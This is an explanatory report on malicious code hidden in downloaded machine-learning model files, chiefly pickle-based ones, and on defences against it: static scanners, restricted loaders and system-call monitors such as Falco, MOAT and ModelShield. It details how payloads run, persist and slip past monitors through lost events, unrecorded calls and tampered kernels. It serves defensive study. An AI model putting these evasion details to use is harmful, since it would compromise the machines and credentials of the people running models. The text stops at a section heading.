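# Runtime Monitoring of AI Machines for Malicious Code Hidden in Downloaded Model Files

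## How a model file can run code, and three ways to guard against it

Runtime monitoring software watches a computer while it loads or runs a downloaded machine-learning model, and raises an alarm when the computer's processes do something that task doesn't require, such as opening a command shell or sending out passwords. Training a model from scratch is expensive, so many users download a trained one from a public site called a model hub. Hugging Face, the largest hub, hosted over 2.1 million models when it was surveyed for *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro et al., 2025). Researchers have found malware in some files there that profiles the machine, steals credentials or gives an attacker remote control (Kellas, Li et al., *PickleBall*, 2025).

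These attacks target the machine, not the model's answers. The machine is often an AI node, a single computer, usually a server with graphics processors, that loads, trains or serves models. The payload, which is the malicious code or data an attacker placed in the model file, runs with the same privileges as the program that loaded the model. If that program can read customer records or cloud keys, so can the payload.

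### What a model file contains

A model file is the file, or set of files, in which someone publishes a trained model. It consists mostly of weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training has adjusted. The program that loads the weights also needs the architecture (which layers the model has and how they connect) and various settings. For a chat model, it also needs a chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. Publishers of unusual architectures sometimes add their own Python code.

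Serialisation writes an in-memory object to a file, and deserialisation rebuilds the object from that file. A model in memory is a structure of nested objects, each belonging to a class that some library defines, so the loader has to recreate that structure rather than just copy numbers. Some formats describe the structure as data, for example in a text listing of layers, while others store instructions for rebuilding it. Digregorio and colleagues call these approaches data-based and code-based.

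Files from PyTorch, a widely used framework (a library for building and running models), are normally ZIP archives, according to the developers' note *Serialization semantics*. One folder in the archive holds the weights as plain numbers. The danger comes from a much smaller file beside that folder, which contains the instructions for assembling the numbers into a model and is written in pickle, Python's built-in serialisation format.

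### How pickle loading works

A pickle file is a program. Its instructions run on a simple virtual machine inside Python, which keeps intermediate results on a stack, a pile where the newest item lies on top. From the account by Kellas and colleagues, the steps are these:

1. An instruction names a function or class and the module that holds it. The loader imports it and puts it on the stack.
2. Further instructions put the arguments on the stack: numbers, text, or objects that the loader built earlier.
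3. A call instruction makes the loader run the function with those arguments and put the result on the stack.
4. Other instructions may fill in or change the attributes of the new object. At the stop instruction, the loader returns the object on top of the stack to the program that wanted the model.

Legitimate software needs step 3. For example, a library that stores its arrays in a special way can specify which function should rebuild them and with what arguments. Pickle writes the function's name and arguments into the file when someone saves an array, and calls the function when someone loads the file.

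The standard loader accepts any function name. An attacker can write a file that names a function for running operating-system commands and supplies a command as the argument. The loader calls that function while it is still assembling the model, so inspecting the finished model is too late to prevent the attack. The remaining instructions in the file can then build a working model, so the user sees nothing wrong.

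The documentation for Python's *pickle* module warns that it "is not secure" and that users should unpickle only data they trust. It also explains that pickle stores a function by name and never stores its code. This matters for detection because a malicious pickle need not contain a malicious function. It can call one already installed on the victim's machine. The same file can therefore do damage on one machine and fail with an error on another that lacks the required library.

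### Formats compared

A downloaded model can run code because its file format allows it by design, because the software that reads the file has a flaw, or because the publisher ships other files containing code with the weights. The table draws on the classification by Digregorio and colleagues. For the last two rows, it draws on Kellas and colleagues and on *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026).

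| Format | What the file holds | How code can run |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Instructions for rebuilding almost any Python object | By design |
| PyTorch (.pt, .pth) | A pickle plus raw weights | By design under the unrestricted loader; through a flaw under the restricted one |
| Joblib (common with the scikit-learn library) | Python objects, stored through pickle | By design |
| Keras (.keras) | A JSON text description plus weights | By design if the user turns safe mode off; otherwise through a flaw |
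| TensorFlow SavedModel | A graph of computations plus weights | By design, through the operations in the graph |
| ONNX | A graph limited to predefined operators, plus weights | Through a flaw, or through extra operator libraries shipped beside it |
| safetensors | Weights and a short description of them | Through a flaw in the reader, or through Python code shipped beside it |
| GGUF | Weights, settings and often a chat template | Through a flaw in the reader, including in how it runs the template |

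Sources disagree about how safe TensorFlow's SavedModel format is. *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (2026) rates it as inherently more secure than pickle because it separates a model's structure from its execution and does not directly run arbitrary Python. TensorFlow's developers, in their security policy, describe models as programs and equate using an untrusted model with running untrusted code. Both descriptions are accurate but partial. A SavedModel holds no Python, but its graph can include operations that read files or use the network, and an attacker can do a lot with those. The developers' judgement is the better guide when deciding whether to load a stranger's file.

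Even a data-based format can let a model file run code. Keras, a framework closely tied to TensorFlow, supports Lambda layers, which wrap arbitrary Python code inside a model. Its safe mode, on by default, blocks these layers from loading, but Digregorio and colleagues found ways to run code with safe mode on. The Keras developers fixed the flaws, but Google's security staff told the researchers that they "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary". ONNX has a better record so far. Kellas and colleagues note that attackers could abuse some of its operations in particular settings, but they knew of no real attack that had done so.

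Hugging Face created safetensors so that people could share weights in a format that cannot execute code, according to its *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026). The format has so few operations that there is little to abuse, and independent auditors have examined it. GGUF, introduced in 2023, is used mainly to load and run large language models quickly. Ali and Case class both as weight-only formats, but the label fits safetensors better because a GGUF file can also contain a chat template, a small program that the software running it has to confine.

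Even a safe weights format such as safetensors does not protect users from malicious code in the model's architecture, which they still need to run the model. For an unusual model, that code may come from the same stranger as the weights. Hugging Face's Transformers library requires the user to permit such code through a setting named trust_remote_code. PyTorch Hub, a service for loading models from code repositories, downloads a repository and runs its loading code as part of normal use. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, a follow-up study by Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026), describes weights-only sharing as shifting trust elsewhere without removing the need for it.

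### Why pickle persists

Pickle is still common, even though security researchers have publicised its dangers since 2011 and safetensors appeared in 2022. Kellas and colleagues measured its use on Hugging Face at ten points over about two years, counting only repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In the last measurement, in March 2025, 44.9% of the 16,661 such repositories contained pickle files. People downloaded those with pickle files more than 2.1 billion times a month. Repositories that offered only pickle accounted for over 400 million of those downloads and included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models.

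The 2.1 billion figure overstates the exposure, because most of those downloads were of repositories that also offered safetensors, and their users may never open the pickle copy. The 400 million figure is closer to a count of downloads where the user had no alternative, although it also counts how often files were downloaded, not how often they were loaded. Both figures were rising at the time.

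Pickle remains in use for several reasons. It can store nearly any Python object, while safetensors stores only weights. PyTorch users are familiar with pickle, and converting a model to another format sometimes breaks compatibility. Publishers who do convert often leave the old file in place. Large language models are a partial exception, since leading developers now release theirs in safetensors or GGUF. Yet Kellas and colleagues found modified versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 that came with an extra pickle file containing only the training settings.

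### When the harm occurs

The best-known attacks run their payload within the call that loads the file, before the user has given the model any input. Almost all the malicious models that researchers have found on Hugging Face use pickle.

Harm can also begin during inference, when the model processes an input. An operation inside a TensorFlow graph may run only when the model computes something. A pickle can also have a delayed effect by replacing one of the model object's methods with a reference to the payload, which runs when that method is first used. Monitoring that ends once the model has loaded will miss both. Even harmless software sometimes mixes loading with inference. Kellas and colleagues found two models for the speech library MeloTTS that opened another pickle file during inference. Digregorio and colleagues include training as another phase to monitor, since users often train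 a downloaded model further on their own data.

In other cases the damage comes later, in a different process. While the model loads, the payload writes a start-up script, adds a scheduled task or replaces an installed program. The model then works normally and its process ends. Hours or days later, the operating system runs what the payload left behind. Ali and Case's system looks for this kind of persistence, among other behaviours. A monitor that follows only the model's process and its descendants can detect the file being written but not the program that later runs from it, so it has to flag the write itself as suspicious.

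### Static scanners

A static scanner inspects a model file without loading it. For a pickle, it can list the functions that the file names and compare them with a denylist of functions considered dangerous. This is quick and exposes the scanning machine to little risk. It can also reveal a payload that would stay dormant in a test run. Hugging Face scans uploads with a general antivirus program and its own pickle scanner, and adds results from outside security companies.

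Denylists are incomplete because Python's standard library and the common machine-learning libraries contain many functions that can, directly or indirectly, start a program or execute text as code. An attacker can use one that the list omits. Adding more functions to the list does not solve the problem, because the same function may be harmless or harmful depending on its arguments.

Ordinary programs, for example, often call the array-loading function in NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical arrays. Kellas and colleagues found malicious models that used calls of this kind to load a further payload, which the scanner ModelScan did not detect. Ali and Case ran a file from the same collection in which the function only rebuilt an array from bytes already in memory, which was harmless. A scanner that blocks the function will reject harmless models, and one that allows it will miss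 some attacks. A scanner can also examine the function's arguments, but the file may compute them during loading or fetch the harmful part from elsewhere.

### Restricted loaders

A restricted loader permits only an allowlist of approved functions while it rebuilds a model, so it blocks even dangerous functions that nobody has thought of. The most widely used example is PyTorch's weights-only mode, which has been the default since version 2.6. It accepts arrays, basic data types and a short list of functions needed to rebuild them, and it refuses to import anything else during loading. PyTorch's announcement *BC-Breaking Change* justified the new default on the grounds that a pickle can easily run arbitrary functions. It cited an intern at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, who had attacked large training runs by planting code in saved models.

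The restriction also stops some harmless models from loading. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle and found that 219 (15.4%) contained a model that needed a function outside the default list. People were downloading those repositories 79.6 million times a month. A user whose model is blocked can approve the missing function or turn the restriction off. The developers of flair, a text-processing library, turn it off in their own code so that their models will load. Kellas and colleagues built a system called PickleBall that tries to avoid the problem by deriving a separate allowlist for each library from its source code.

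A restricted loader shows which functions a file requested and can block a forbidden call before it runs. It gives no information about inference or about Python code shipped with the weights. The loader itself also has flaws. *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026), published in the GitHub Advisory Database in January 2026, described how a crafted file could corrupt memory in weights-only mode. PyTorch's developers fixed the flaw in version 2.10.0. In their security policy, they describe the mode as "secure to our knowledge" but acknowledge that it has a much larger attack surface than safetensors. The reference page for *torch.load*, the PyTorch function that opens model files, still includes the warning "Never load data from an untrusted source."

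### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor is software or hardware that observes what processes do while a model loads or runs. Most monitors in the research literature record system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system's kernel, for example to open a file, start a process or connect to a network. Some use eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, checked programs inside the kernel when chosen events occur.

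Runtime monitoring is useful because code's effects are harder to disguise than the names of the functions it calls. An attacker can start a shell with many different functions, but each normally makes a request to the kernel to start a process. Monitoring also does not depend on the file format, and it can continue after loading has finished.

A runtime monitor can only detect what happens while it is running. If a malicious payload waits for a particular input or needs a library that the machine lacks, the monitor may have nothing to detect. A monitor that only records and reports also sends its alert after the suspicious action has begun.

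A plain recording of system calls is not enough for attribution, which means working out whether the model file, the framework or something else on the machine caused a given call. According to Ali and Case, a single call to load a model can produce thousands of system calls, many of them from the framework, the graphics-processor software or other installed packages.

The methods complement each other because a scanner can find code that never runs, and a monitor can find effects that no scanner has a rule for. Digregorio and colleagues propose combining static scanning to reject known attacks with little overhead, restricted loading to block particular dangerous mechanisms, and runtime monitoring to detect new attacks and those that begin after loading.

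### Sandbox analysis and production monitoring

People use runtime monitors in two settings. In sandbox analysis, someone runs the model on an isolated test machine before deployment to see what it does. In production monitoring, the monitor continuously watches the machines where models are in real use. Evidence about one setting does not automatically apply to the other.

Ali and Case's system is an example of sandbox analysis. It loads each model in a separate process with limits on memory, processor time and the number of child processes. It then works out what input the model expects and supplies an artificial one, such as a random image or a sequence of tokens (the units of text that a language model reads). The researchers ran it on virtual machines with four processor cores and 16 GB of memory each. Little else runs in a sandbox like this, it need not contain real secrets, and a slow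 analysis delays only the verdict. But because the input is artificial and the run is short, a payload that waits for a specific condition may never run.

A payload that stayed inactive in the test may activate on a production node, which has real inputs and credentials. The node may also be serving other models, fetching updates, writing logs and accepting connections from administrators. The monitor must not mistake this activity for an attack, and it must not slow the service much. When it raises an alarm, someone has to decide whether to stop a machine that customers are using.

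"Sandbox" also has another, related meaning. When TensorFlow's developers advise users to run untrusted models in a sandbox, they mean permanent confinement, which limits what a payload can reach whether or not anyone detects it.

Most of the published evidence concerns sandbox analysis. Ali and Case ran models in test environments, as did Digregorio and colleagues, and both teams counted false positives (harmless models flagged as malicious) and false negatives (malicious models the system missed). Those counts measure how well a system screens files before use. They are weaker evidence of how well it would work on a production node, where the monitor has to pick out one model's behaviour from everything else on the machine, and where a low rate of false alarms per file could still mean many alarms a week.

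## How a host monitor sees what a process does

A running program, or process, cannot reach the disk, the network or another process directly. The processor runs ordinary programs in a restricted mode that lets them calculate and use their own memory but not control devices. Only the kernel, the core of the operating system, has full control. To read a file, for example, a process makes a system call. It passes the kernel a few arguments and a number that identifies the operation, and the kernel checks permissions, carries it out and returns a result.

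A payload in any file format needs system calls to affect the rest of the machine, so most monitors watch them. Digregorio and colleagues considered watching the framework's own functions instead, but rejected the idea because attackers can misuse those functions. For example, a flaw in Keras let a model file turn off safe mode as the file loaded, and a monitor inside Keras would be open to the same kind of manipulation.

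A monitor learns little from the name of a system call without its arguments. On Linux, *mmap* may load part of a file or reserve memory, and *clone* may start a new process or another thread within the same one. Many arguments are references. When a process opens a file or creates a network connection, the kernel returns a small number, the file descriptor, which later calls use. To interpret "read from descriptor 7", a monitor has to remember what descriptor 7 refers to in that process. By convention, a program takes its input from descriptor 0, writes its output to 1 and sends error messages to 2.

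### Profiling programs by their system calls

In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues proposed detecting intrusions by learning the sequences of system calls a program normally makes. They studied programs with full administrator rights because these can do the most damage and behave fairly consistently.

One method first records which system calls follow which during normal runs. Suppose a normal run makes eight calls: *open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close*. With a lookahead of three, the method records which calls come one, two and three places after each call. For *open*, it records *read* and *getrlimit* at one place, *mmap* at two, and *mmap* and *close* at three. It then checks each pair of calls in a new run, and the distance between them, against this record. If the fourth call changes from *mmap* to *open*, four pairs don't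 match. A run of L calls with a lookahead of k contains k(L − (k + 1)/2) pairs, which is 18 here, so the mismatch rate is 4/18, or 22%.

The researchers tested the method mainly on sendmail, a mail server. They sent it 112 artificial messages, which produced over 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 distinct pairs. Almost no new pairs appeared after the first 3,000 calls. In ordinary runs of ten other common commands and servers, about 5% to 32% of sequences were missing from sendmail's profile, which clearly distinguished those programs from sendmail.

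Attacks on sendmail itself stood out less. With a window of six calls, between 0.3% and 4.2% of sequences in the successful attacks were abnormal. A harmless fault, in which two mail accounts endlessly forwarded messages to each other, made 1.8% of sequences abnormal. A threshold high enough to ignore that fault would have missed the weakest attack. The researchers had not yet tried the method on a working mail server, so their figures do not give a false-alarm rate.

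In a 1998 follow-up, Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji reported that short sequences of system calls separated normal from abnormal behaviour well in several common Unix programs. Critics replied that such methods raise many false alarms and that an attacker can imitate normal sequences. The 1996 method also ignored the calls' arguments, so it could not distinguish opening a model file from opening a password file. Current monitors still rely on system calls but also record the arguments.

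### Five mechanisms compared

Linux offers several ways to observe system calls or the operations behind them. The table builds on a survey by Digregorio and colleagues.

| Mechanism | What it observes | Can it block? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ptrace | Every system call of the traced processes, and their memory | Yes | High: the process stops at every call |
| seccomp filter | The number of the call and its raw arguments | Yes | Low: a short check inside the kernel |
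| eBPF | System calls, kernel functions and security checks | At some attachment points | Fairly low: it runs in the kernel and passes on selected events |
| Linux Security Module (LSM) | Sensitive operations, and the file, program or connection involved | Yes | Low: it runs only at sensitive operations |
| Kernel module | Anything in the kernel | Yes, if its developers build that in | Low, but a bug can crash the machine |

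Debuggers use ptrace, and so does strace, the command-line tool Forrest and colleagues used to collect their data. At each system call, the kernel stops the process and wakes the monitor, which reads the arguments and lets the process continue. This switching between programs makes ptrace slow. Digregorio and colleagues use it in MOAT, their system for testing model files, where they consider the delay acceptable. For continuous monitoring, they recommend a mechanism with less overhead.

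eBPF runs the monitoring code inside the kernel, so the monitored process does not have to wait for a second program. Ali and Case chose eBPF for their system, ModelShield, and note that the monitored process cannot detect it, whereas malware can detect ptrace. Before an eBPF program may run, the kernel's verifier checks it and limits its length and memory use. ModelShield therefore writes only a short record of each call in the kernel and leaves most of the decoding to a program outside it.

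Seccomp filters are similar to eBPF programs but more restricted. A filter can examine a system call's arguments only as numbers, so it cannot read a file name that an argument points to in memory. It can stop a model server from starting any other program, but it cannot let the server open the model file while blocking the password file. This makes seccomp better suited to confining a process than to finding out what the process did.

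A Linux Security Module (LSM) adds checks at the points where the kernel is about to open a file, start a program or make a connection. By then the kernel has identified the file the request concerns, so a policy can refer to it. The widely used access-control systems SELinux and AppArmor work this way. Digregorio and colleagues point out that LSMs usually need administrator rights and apply to the whole machine. That makes it awkward to allow an action while a model loads and forbid it during inference.

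A kernel module can observe as much as an eBPF program, but no verifier checks it first. The monitoring tool Falco can use either. Degioanni (2021), who founded Sysdig, which first developed Falco, says the two versions do the same job, but the module is slightly more efficient and eBPF is safer.

### A remote shell, event by event

A shell is a program that runs typed commands. In one common attack, the victim's machine connects to the attacker's and hands over control of a shell. A monitor records roughly these events:

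1. The process creates a socket, an endpoint for network communication. The kernel returns a descriptor, say 5.
2. The process connects descriptor 5 to an outside address. The monitor records the address and port.
3. The process copies descriptor 5 onto descriptors 0, 1 and 2. Whatever arrives over the network now counts as typed input, and all output and error messages go back over the network.
4. The process replaces itself with a shell, which inherits the three descriptors. The person at the other end can now type commands.

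Harmless software does all of these things. A model server connects to the network to download weights, a program redirects another program's output to a log, and a library may start a shell to run a compiler. Digregorio and colleagues tested a tool called ModelTracer, which treats any socket created during loading as a sign of malice. It flagged a harmless model because a supporting library created a socket when Python imported it.

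The shared socket distinguishes the attack. Suppose a program downloads a file over descriptor 5, then starts a shell script and redirects its output to a log file on descriptor 6. A monitor that only lists the calls will record much the same ones as in the attack. A monitor that also tracks descriptors can show that the script's output goes to a file and that nobody outside is sending the script commands. Ali and Case's pattern for this attack therefore requires the redirected descriptors to lead to the connected socket.

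The order of events matters too, because a shell that finished before the connection opened cannot have been controlled through it. But a monitor that accepts only one order will miss variants. In one malicious model that Ali and Case found on Hugging Face, the shell started first and then opened the connection itself. ModelShield caught this with separate patterns for the start of a shell and for a suspicious outgoing connection.

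To track descriptors, a monitor must record routine events, such as closing files and starting processes, as well as suspicious calls. The kernel reuses a descriptor number once the process has closed it, and a new process inherits its parent's descriptors. A monitor that misses these events may associate the shell with the wrong socket.

### From events to alerts: Falco, Tetragon and Tracee

Falco is an open-source monitor for servers in general and belongs to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation. Its driver, either a kernel module or an eBPF program, captures events in the kernel. According to Falco's developers, one library manages the capture and another adds context to the data, including the name of the process, the process that started it, and its container (an isolated group of processes with its own set of files). Falco compares this data with its rules and issues an alert when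 a rule matches.

According to Falco's *Kernel Events*, a record contains the time, the thread that made the call, the type of event and its parameters. For *dup3*, a call that copies a descriptor, the parameters are the result, the old descriptor, the new descriptor and option flags. This record is enough to reconstruct step 3 of the remote shell if Falco has already recorded what the old descriptor refers to.

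Falco's choice of drivers has narrowed. CNCF's *Falco update what's new in Falco 0.25* (2020) announced a driver that used ptrace, for users who had no access to the host's kernel. Falco's developers later scheduled it for removal. Version 0.44.0, released in May 2026, dropped the older eBPF driver in favour of a newer one (Falco, 2026).

Falco's *Default Rules* contains a rule for step 3. The rule raises an alert when a process in a container copies an internet connection's descriptor onto descriptor 0, 1 or 2, unless the administrator has listed the activity as expected. The alert includes the process, its command line, its user, its ancestor processes and the connection.

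This rule can give an earlier warning than Ali and Case's full sequence because it does not require a shell to start. It can also catch attacks that use another program instead of a shell. However, it produces more false alarms, and Falco's developers warn that it may be noisy. It also applies only inside containers, so it would not raise an alert on an AI node that loads models directly on the host.

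Falco loads only the rules that its developers class as stable unless the administrator adds others. A default installation therefore lacks the less mature rules that detect new scheduled tasks and changes to a shell's start-up files, although a payload can use either method to run again after the model's process has ended. Falco's developers have also deprecated and turned off a rule that reports connections to any destination outside an approved list, partly because each site must first work out its own list. That may be easier for an AI node that contacts only a few known services than for a general-purpose server.

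Tetragon, part of the Cilium networking project, and Tracee, from the security company Aqua Security, also collect events through eBPF. A Tetragon policy specifies which kernel function or system call to watch, which arguments to check and what to do when a call matches. Tetragon can apply these conditions inside the kernel, which reduces the number of events it passes on, and it can kill the process or make the call fail. Tracee applies detection rules, called signatures, to a stream of kernel events. Its policies select the events to collect and the processes or containers to watch.

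Falco's developers explain that a filter inside the kernel runs while the application waits, so complicated checks can slow the application down. The filter also has only the raw arguments and cannot easily relate one event to another. Filtering in the kernel therefore suits simple conditions, such as a forbidden file name, better than a sequence like the remote shell.

Digregorio and colleagues note that general monitors such as Falco are not designed to follow a model through loading and inference. Falco can report that a Python process started a shell, but not which model file caused it.

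### What the sensors miss

The kernel passes events to the monitor through fixed-size areas of memory called buffers. If events arrive faster than the monitor can process them, the buffers fill up and later events are lost. Because a model produces calls in bursts, Ali and Case run it in one process while a second process continuously empties the buffer. This separation also preserves the record if the model crashes.

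According to rough figures that Falco's developers collected from users, Falco usually handles fewer than about 1,000 events a second per processor without trouble, but may have difficulty keeping up with more than 3,000. The developers consider it acceptable to lose 1% to 2% of events on a site's busiest servers. A participant in a GitHub discussion calculated that one machine was producing over 21 million events a second, and wrote that Falco could not yet handle this.

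Small losses matter more when a monitor looks for a sequence of events than when it looks for a single event. The remote shell produces six calls, counting each of the three copies separately. If a monitor lost 1% to 2% of events at random and needed all six, it would miss between 6% and 11% of such attacks. This is only an illustration, because real losses come in bursts. Those bursts are more likely at busy moments, such as when a large model is loading, which is also when a payload is likely to run. Falco checks for lost events every second and can log them, raise an alert or shut itself down. An administrator who sets it to ignore them may mistake an incomplete record for a lack of activity.

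Monitors also reduce the load by not recording some calls. By default, Falco records the calls that its active rules need and those it uses to track processes and descriptors. It normally ignores *write*, which programs use constantly, and its rules for file changes check whether a process opened the file for writing. According to Falco's *Modern eBPF probe is ready to shine*, the Falco drivers report some other calls without their parameters, so a monitor can tell that the call happened but not what it acted on.

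System call arguments are also hard to read reliably. When a process makes a connection, it gives the kernel a pointer to the memory that holds the address. The monitor has to copy the address during the call because the process may soon reuse that memory. ModelShield copies network addresses inside the kernel and keeps a list of which file each descriptor refers to. Even so, the process might change the memory after the monitor copies it but before the kernel reads it. LSM checks avoid this problem because they act on what the kernel has already read.

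Some kernel interfaces let a program request file or network operations without a separate system call for each, so a monitor that hooks only the ordinary calls can miss those operations. Memory mapping leaves a smaller gap. Once a process maps a file into memory, it can read the contents without further calls, so the monitor can detect that the process had access to the file but not which parts it read.

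A monitor that traces system calls cannot see a program's calculations. Digregorio and colleagues found that the overhead of tracing inference depended little on the size of the model, because multiplying matrices makes no system calls. They ran their models on CPUs, but the same applies to work inside a graphics processor. A monitor can record the requests a program sends to the graphics driver, but not the calculations that follow. If a payload used the graphics processor to mine cryptocurrency, the monitor might detect its network traffic but would have no direct record of the mining.

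All these methods also depend on an intact kernel. An attacker with administrator or kernel access could stop the monitor or make the kernel report false events. Ali and Case assume that the attacker starts without such access, and they do not try to defend the monitor against one who gains it later. Since a payload has the same privileges as the program that loads the model, running that program as an ordinary user helps protect the monitor too. Falco has a rule that reports attempts to load a kernel module from a container, but such an alert is reliable only if it reaches another machine before the attacker can alter or delete it.

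## How a monitor decides that a model's behaviour is malicious

Even a complete record of system calls does not show which of them a model file caused. A single function call to load a model can trigger thousands of system calls, as the framework imports its modules, the operating system links the process to shared libraries and the graphics software looks for hardware. A payload's calls are mixed in with these. Ali and Case point out that nothing at the kernel level distinguishes the model's calls from the rest.

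*Malicious ML Model Detection by Learning Dynamic Behaviors* (Nambiar, Pradhan and Soremekun, 2026) describes another harmless model that ModelTracer flagged because of a socket. The process had attached the socket to the loopback address, which a machine uses to send data to itself. A library was probably checking whether the machine supported IPv6, the newer version of the internet protocol.

Frameworks make it harder to attribute activity to a model because they spread work across threads and child processes. A thread pool, a set of threads that a program keeps ready, may give the same thread several unrelated tasks in turn, and Python does not automatically pass a task's identity to the pooled thread that runs it. Each child process also gets a new process ID. A monitor that follows only the thread that called the loader will soon lose track of the model's activity.

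A monitor needs more than attribution to decide whether a call is harmful. A payload can do damage through the framework's own functions, and a harmless model may bring code that opens files. Three research systems published in 2026 combine attribution with a judgement of harm in different ways. MOAT starts watching only after most of the background activity is over, then reports any action not on a short list of allowed actions. ModelShield labels each call with the framework operation in progress and searches for known sequences of harmful steps. DynaHug counts every call and compares the totals with those of popular models.

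### MOAT: a list of expected actions

Digregorio and colleagues define an action as any operation by a running program that involves the host system, such as reading a file or starting a process. Within the set A of all possible actions, the expected actions E are those that fit what the program is supposed to do in its current situation. All other actions are unexpected and form the set U = A \ E. The malicious actions M, which are meant to harm the system, are a subset of U.

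An action includes its type, target and purpose, so opening the model file to read it is a different action from opening it to change it. Which actions are expected also depends on the situation. When a user saves a note in a text editor, the editor is expected to write to that note but not to the system's password file.

A monitor can only check whether an action belongs to E, because membership in M depends on the action's goal, which the monitor cannot observe. MOAT therefore treats everything in U as suspicious, which works well only if U contains little besides M. The definition also places every malicious action outside E, but a real list of expected actions may include some. If the list permits reads from a whole folder that contains a secret file, a malicious read of that file will pass as expected.

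A list like this would not work for software in general, because an action that is normal for one program may be strange for another. Two text editors, for example, may keep their temporary files in different places. Digregorio and colleagues argue that models on the same framework do not differ in this way. The same loading function reads them all, and the files mostly supply different numbers and a different arrangement of standard parts. Whatever the model is for, loading means reading files and building objects in memory, and inference is mostly arithmetic. One list can therefore serve every model in a given framework and phase, and the researchers call it the execution boundary.

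The argument is weaker for models that include their own code. A custom component might download a word list while the model loads, which would be harmless but outside the boundary. Digregorio and colleagues accept the risk of such false alarms and regard any model as suspicious if it contacts a remote server while loading from a local file.

### How the researchers built the lists

RE-MOAT is the working version of MOAT for Linux. It translates system calls into twelve kinds of action, such as reading files, using the network and starting a process. The researchers then built the boundaries in three steps:

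1. They ran harmless models and recorded their actions. They generated 600 of these models, 100 in each of six categories covering PyTorch, Torchvision (PyTorch's image library), Keras and TensorFlow. They added about 1,000 public models from Hugging Face to reach parts of the frameworks that the generated ones had not used.
2. They turned the recorded actions into list entries, sometimes grouping many actions into one, such as all reads from a particular folder.
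3. An analyst checked each new entry on the assumption that the model was hostile. If an attacker could abuse the entry, the analyst had to make it narrower, for example by naming individual files instead of the folder.

The researchers finished the lists before they ran any malicious model, so the later tests did not influence them.

RE-MOAT has five boundaries: loading and inference for PyTorch and for Keras, and inference for TensorFlow. Each contains between 4 and 21 entries, but many entries recur, so only 27 are distinct. The table simplifies three of the five boundaries.

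| Action | PyTorch, loading | Keras, loading | TensorFlow, inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read files | Python's folders and the model's folder | The same folders, plus a few system files | The same folders, plus system files that describe the processor and memory settings |
| Change files | PyTorch's temporary loading folders | Not permitted | Not permitted |
| Start another program | Not permitted | Only *uname*, which reports the system's name | Only *uname* |
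| Use the network | Not permitted | Not permitted | Not permitted |
| Print messages | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

A remote shell would cross any of these boundaries at its first step, when the process creates a socket, but a payload that only prints a message would not cross any.

The device entries in these lists cover only the output and error streams, and the researchers ran the frameworks on CPUs. An AI node that moves models onto GPUs would probably need more entries for the GPU driver.

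### Separating the phases

A list for loading is useful only if the monitor can detect when loading begins and ends. In RE-MOAT, a controlling program, the orchestrator, calls the framework. It makes the process send itself a signal, a short notification that the kernel delivers, just before the call and a different signal just after. The tracer intercepts both, starting its checks at the first and stopping at the second.

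The orchestrator also does as much background work as possible before the first signal. It imports the framework, checks for devices and triggers "lazy" initialisation, which is setup that libraries postpone until they are first used. Digregorio and colleagues estimate that RE-MOAT needs about 20 such preparatory steps. One step loads a networking library that caused a false alarm in their tests of ModelTracer, so that the library creates its socket before monitoring starts.

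This prevents much of the attribution problem. For the remaining calls, MOAT does not check whether the framework or the model file was responsible. Because attackers can cause harm through either, the researchers think a call's origin should not excuse it.

The main burden is expert time. According to Digregorio and colleagues, an experienced analyst needs between 10 minutes and 3 hours to check a previously unseen action. They estimate that someone with at least three years' experience in machine learning and systems security could add a new framework, covering loading and inference, in one or two working days. That assumes most checks are quick or existing entries can be reused, since 21 entries at 3 hours each would take 63 hours. The estimate comes from the system's designers, and an outsider might need longer.

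Maintenance may take less work. The researchers used several versions of each framework, including PyTorch 2.5.1 and 2.9.1, without changing a boundary. When they installed ten more libraries for one test, they had to update the orchestrator's preparatory steps but not the lists. They acknowledge that a larger change to a framework could produce new harmless actions, which RE-MOAT would report until someone updated the list.

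### ModelShield: tagging each call

Ali and Case try to record which framework operation was in progress when each system call occurred. Their system, ModelShield, does this in four steps:

1. When Python imports a framework, ModelShield replaces the framework's loading and inference functions with wrappers. A wrapper does a small job of its own and then calls the original function, so the model works as usual.
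2. The wrapper writes a tag into a table that it shares with the kernel. The tag contains an identifier for the operation and the current phase, and the table files it under the number of the current thread.
3. When that thread makes a system call, a small eBPF program looks up the thread's number and copies the tag into the record of the event.
4. When the thread starts another thread or process, a second eBPF program copies the tag to the new one.

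Different models have different methods for inference, such as generating text or classifying data. Once a model has loaded, the wrapper therefore examines the resulting object and wraps its methods too.

Step 4 does not help with thread pools, because their threads already exist when a task arrives. Instead, when Python hands a task to the pool, ModelShield intercepts the handoff and updates the worker's tag. This also stops the worker from keeping its previous task's tag. A child process may make its first calls before its tag is ready, so ModelShield keeps a family tree of threads and processes and uses it to fill in missing tags afterwards.

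If an event still arrives without a tag, ModelShield tries four other sources in order: its table of thread-pool tasks, the family tree, a table that the Python side keeps for each thread, and finally the identity of the model under test, which is always available. Assigning the event to that model is safe in a sandbox that runs one model at a time, because ModelShield records only that model's process and its descendants.

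Engineers had used this kind of tagging for other purposes. *Nahida* (2023) describes an eBPF system that follows a request through several network services, also by watching for new threads and processes. That work exposed a problem with containers, which number their threads separately from the host. The monitor could take a parent's number from one scheme and its child's from the other, and so link the wrong threads. Ali and Case ran ModelShield on virtual machines, so anyone who moved it to an AI node that runs models in containers would have to check that the wrappers and the kernel used the same thread numbers.

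A ModelShield tag shows which operation a call belongs to, but not whether the call came from the framework or the model. While PyTorch's loading function runs, its own calls get the same tag as calls from a payload inside the model file. The tag does exclude activity before or after the operation and on unrelated threads. Ali and Case describe their system as separating the model's behaviour from the framework's noise, but for calls within a single operation, the next stage has to do this.

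### Matching events against attack patterns

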